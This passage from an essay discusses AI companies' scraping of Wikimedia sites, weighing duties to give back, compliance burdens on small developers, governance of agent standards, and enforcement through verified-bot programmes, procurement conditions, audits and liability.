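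This is an argument for a moral duty, and people who see Wikipedia as a gift can reject it. Neither side has to accept damage to the servers, so they disagree mainly about payments beyond the cost of access.

AI companies can give back to Wikimedia in ways other than money. Tarkowski and Valdelli suggest that they tell Wikimedia which questions people ask, which answers get poor ratings and where coverage is thin. Editors could then write the articles that readers are looking for. Companies would have to combine the data from many people first, because a list of individual questions could reveal someone's illness or religion.

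AI companies also have a practical reason to give back. Sarah Hinchliff Pearson of Creative Commons, whom Tarkowski and Valdelli quote, doubts that the reasons for sharing can outweigh the growing pressures against it. If volunteers stop contributing, AI companies too will lose a source they rely on. But no single company has much reason to pay, since its competitors would benefit from the same articles.

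### Who can afford to comply

Stricter norms can be hardest on people they were not aimed at. Nakavo, a two-person company building a trip-planning app, logged in, identified its requests and spread them out to stay within what it believed was a limit of 5,000 an hour, but still had requests refused, according to a Wikimedia Phabricator task. Another developer cached images on users' devices but kept hitting limits that the robot policy did not mention, according to a separate task there. Users of Dillo, a small independent web browser, also had trouble loading Wikimedia's images and suspected that its measures against AI scrapers were the cause.

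A large company could ask an engineer to deal with such problems or buy a contract that includes support. It can also more easily meet the requirement in Illyes and colleagues' draft to keep lists of its IP addresses quickly and reliably available. A student who runs a crawler from a university network may not control the IP addresses it uses.

Companies that collected their data early have another advantage. At 25 megabits a second, a newcomer needs more than seven years to copy Commons, while a company that scraped it before anyone enforced the limits already has the pictures. Strict rules protect that company's lead if it never has to share its copy.

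Without limits, the largest scrapers can take so much capacity that everyone else suffers. A small research group loses more from an outage than a company with its own copy of the data. The basic duties should probably be ones that nearly anyone can meet, such as supplying a contact address and obeying a published speed limit. Site owners can help by documenting every limit and explaining why they have refused a request. More demanding requirements, such as guaranteed address lists or payments, could apply only above a certain volume. Similarly, payment under the CC signals proposal would take the user's financial means into account.

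Research projects and archives need a way to get free access beyond the basic allowance. Wikimedia already lets people apply for this when their work serves its mission. But someone has to judge the applications, and a small museum may not have the staff.

It also matters who writes the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to govern shared methods for connecting AI agents to outside data and services. Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Bloomberg and Cloudflare joined them. Tarkowski warned in Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that the rules might be designed for the convenience of agents, without regard for the sites that supply the information. A seat for Wikimedia would help, but Wikimedia couldn't represent every archive or small developer.

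Khattar and Kostakis also worry about financial influence, so they want a cap on the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one corporate customer or industry can supply. The Foundation already limits Enterprise to 30% of revenue, but a single company could still provide most of that 30%.

### When breaking the rules pays

A crawler that keeps to Wikimedia's bandwidth limit of 25 megabits per second needs about 7.6 years to fetch Commons. A scraper that used 1,000 addresses, each at that limit, would finish in under three days if nothing stopped it. It would also give the Foundation a reason to tighten the limit, which would further slow the crawlers that follow it voluntarily.

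Crawling rules worked better in 1994, when there were few robot operators and they and site owners both gained from cooperating. Nottingham and Krishnan quote a workshop participant who said, "robots.txt is broken and we broke it".

Large companies still have reasons to comply, because they keep dealing with the same publishers, regulators and network services. Cloudflare punished Perplexity by removing it from its list of verified bots, although nobody has shown that this made Perplexity more compliant. The Wikimedia Foundation has discussed with developers its plans for a trusted bots programme, which would give it a similar privilege to withdraw. Losing such privileges would not deter a scraper that never identified itself.

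Customers such as government departments and universities could also require their AI suppliers to list their crawlers, follow published limits and accept responsibility for any scraping firms they hire. The last condition is the most useful, because without it a company could keep its own bots within the limits and buy the same pages from someone else. Customers would need a way to check suppliers' answers, or the requirement would become a formality.

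An independent auditor could do this by examining the company's internal records, which, unlike a website's log, could show where a batch of pages came from and whether it went into a training set. The 2024 workshop left audits and enforcement out of its proposed first round of standards work. The cost of OpenAI's review of its agents' records suggests that audits would also be expensive, though a routine audit could examine only a sample.

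Laws could force companies to open their records or pay for damage. Greig reports that at a Senate hearing in autumn 2026, members of both parties suggested making AI companies liable for harm their agents cause. Liability would encourage companies to supervise their agents even when no site owner was watching. It would need a threshold, so that a student whose faulty program briefly slowed a website didn't face the same penalty as a company that ignored repeated warnings.

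These measures are all hard to apply to an anonymous scraper working through home internet connections. But the data usually has a buyer, and a buyer with a public name and paying customers is easier to find than the scraper. If AI companies had to record where they bought their data and refuse suppliers that couldn't explain how they got it, disguised scraping would become less profitable even when nobody could identify the bot.
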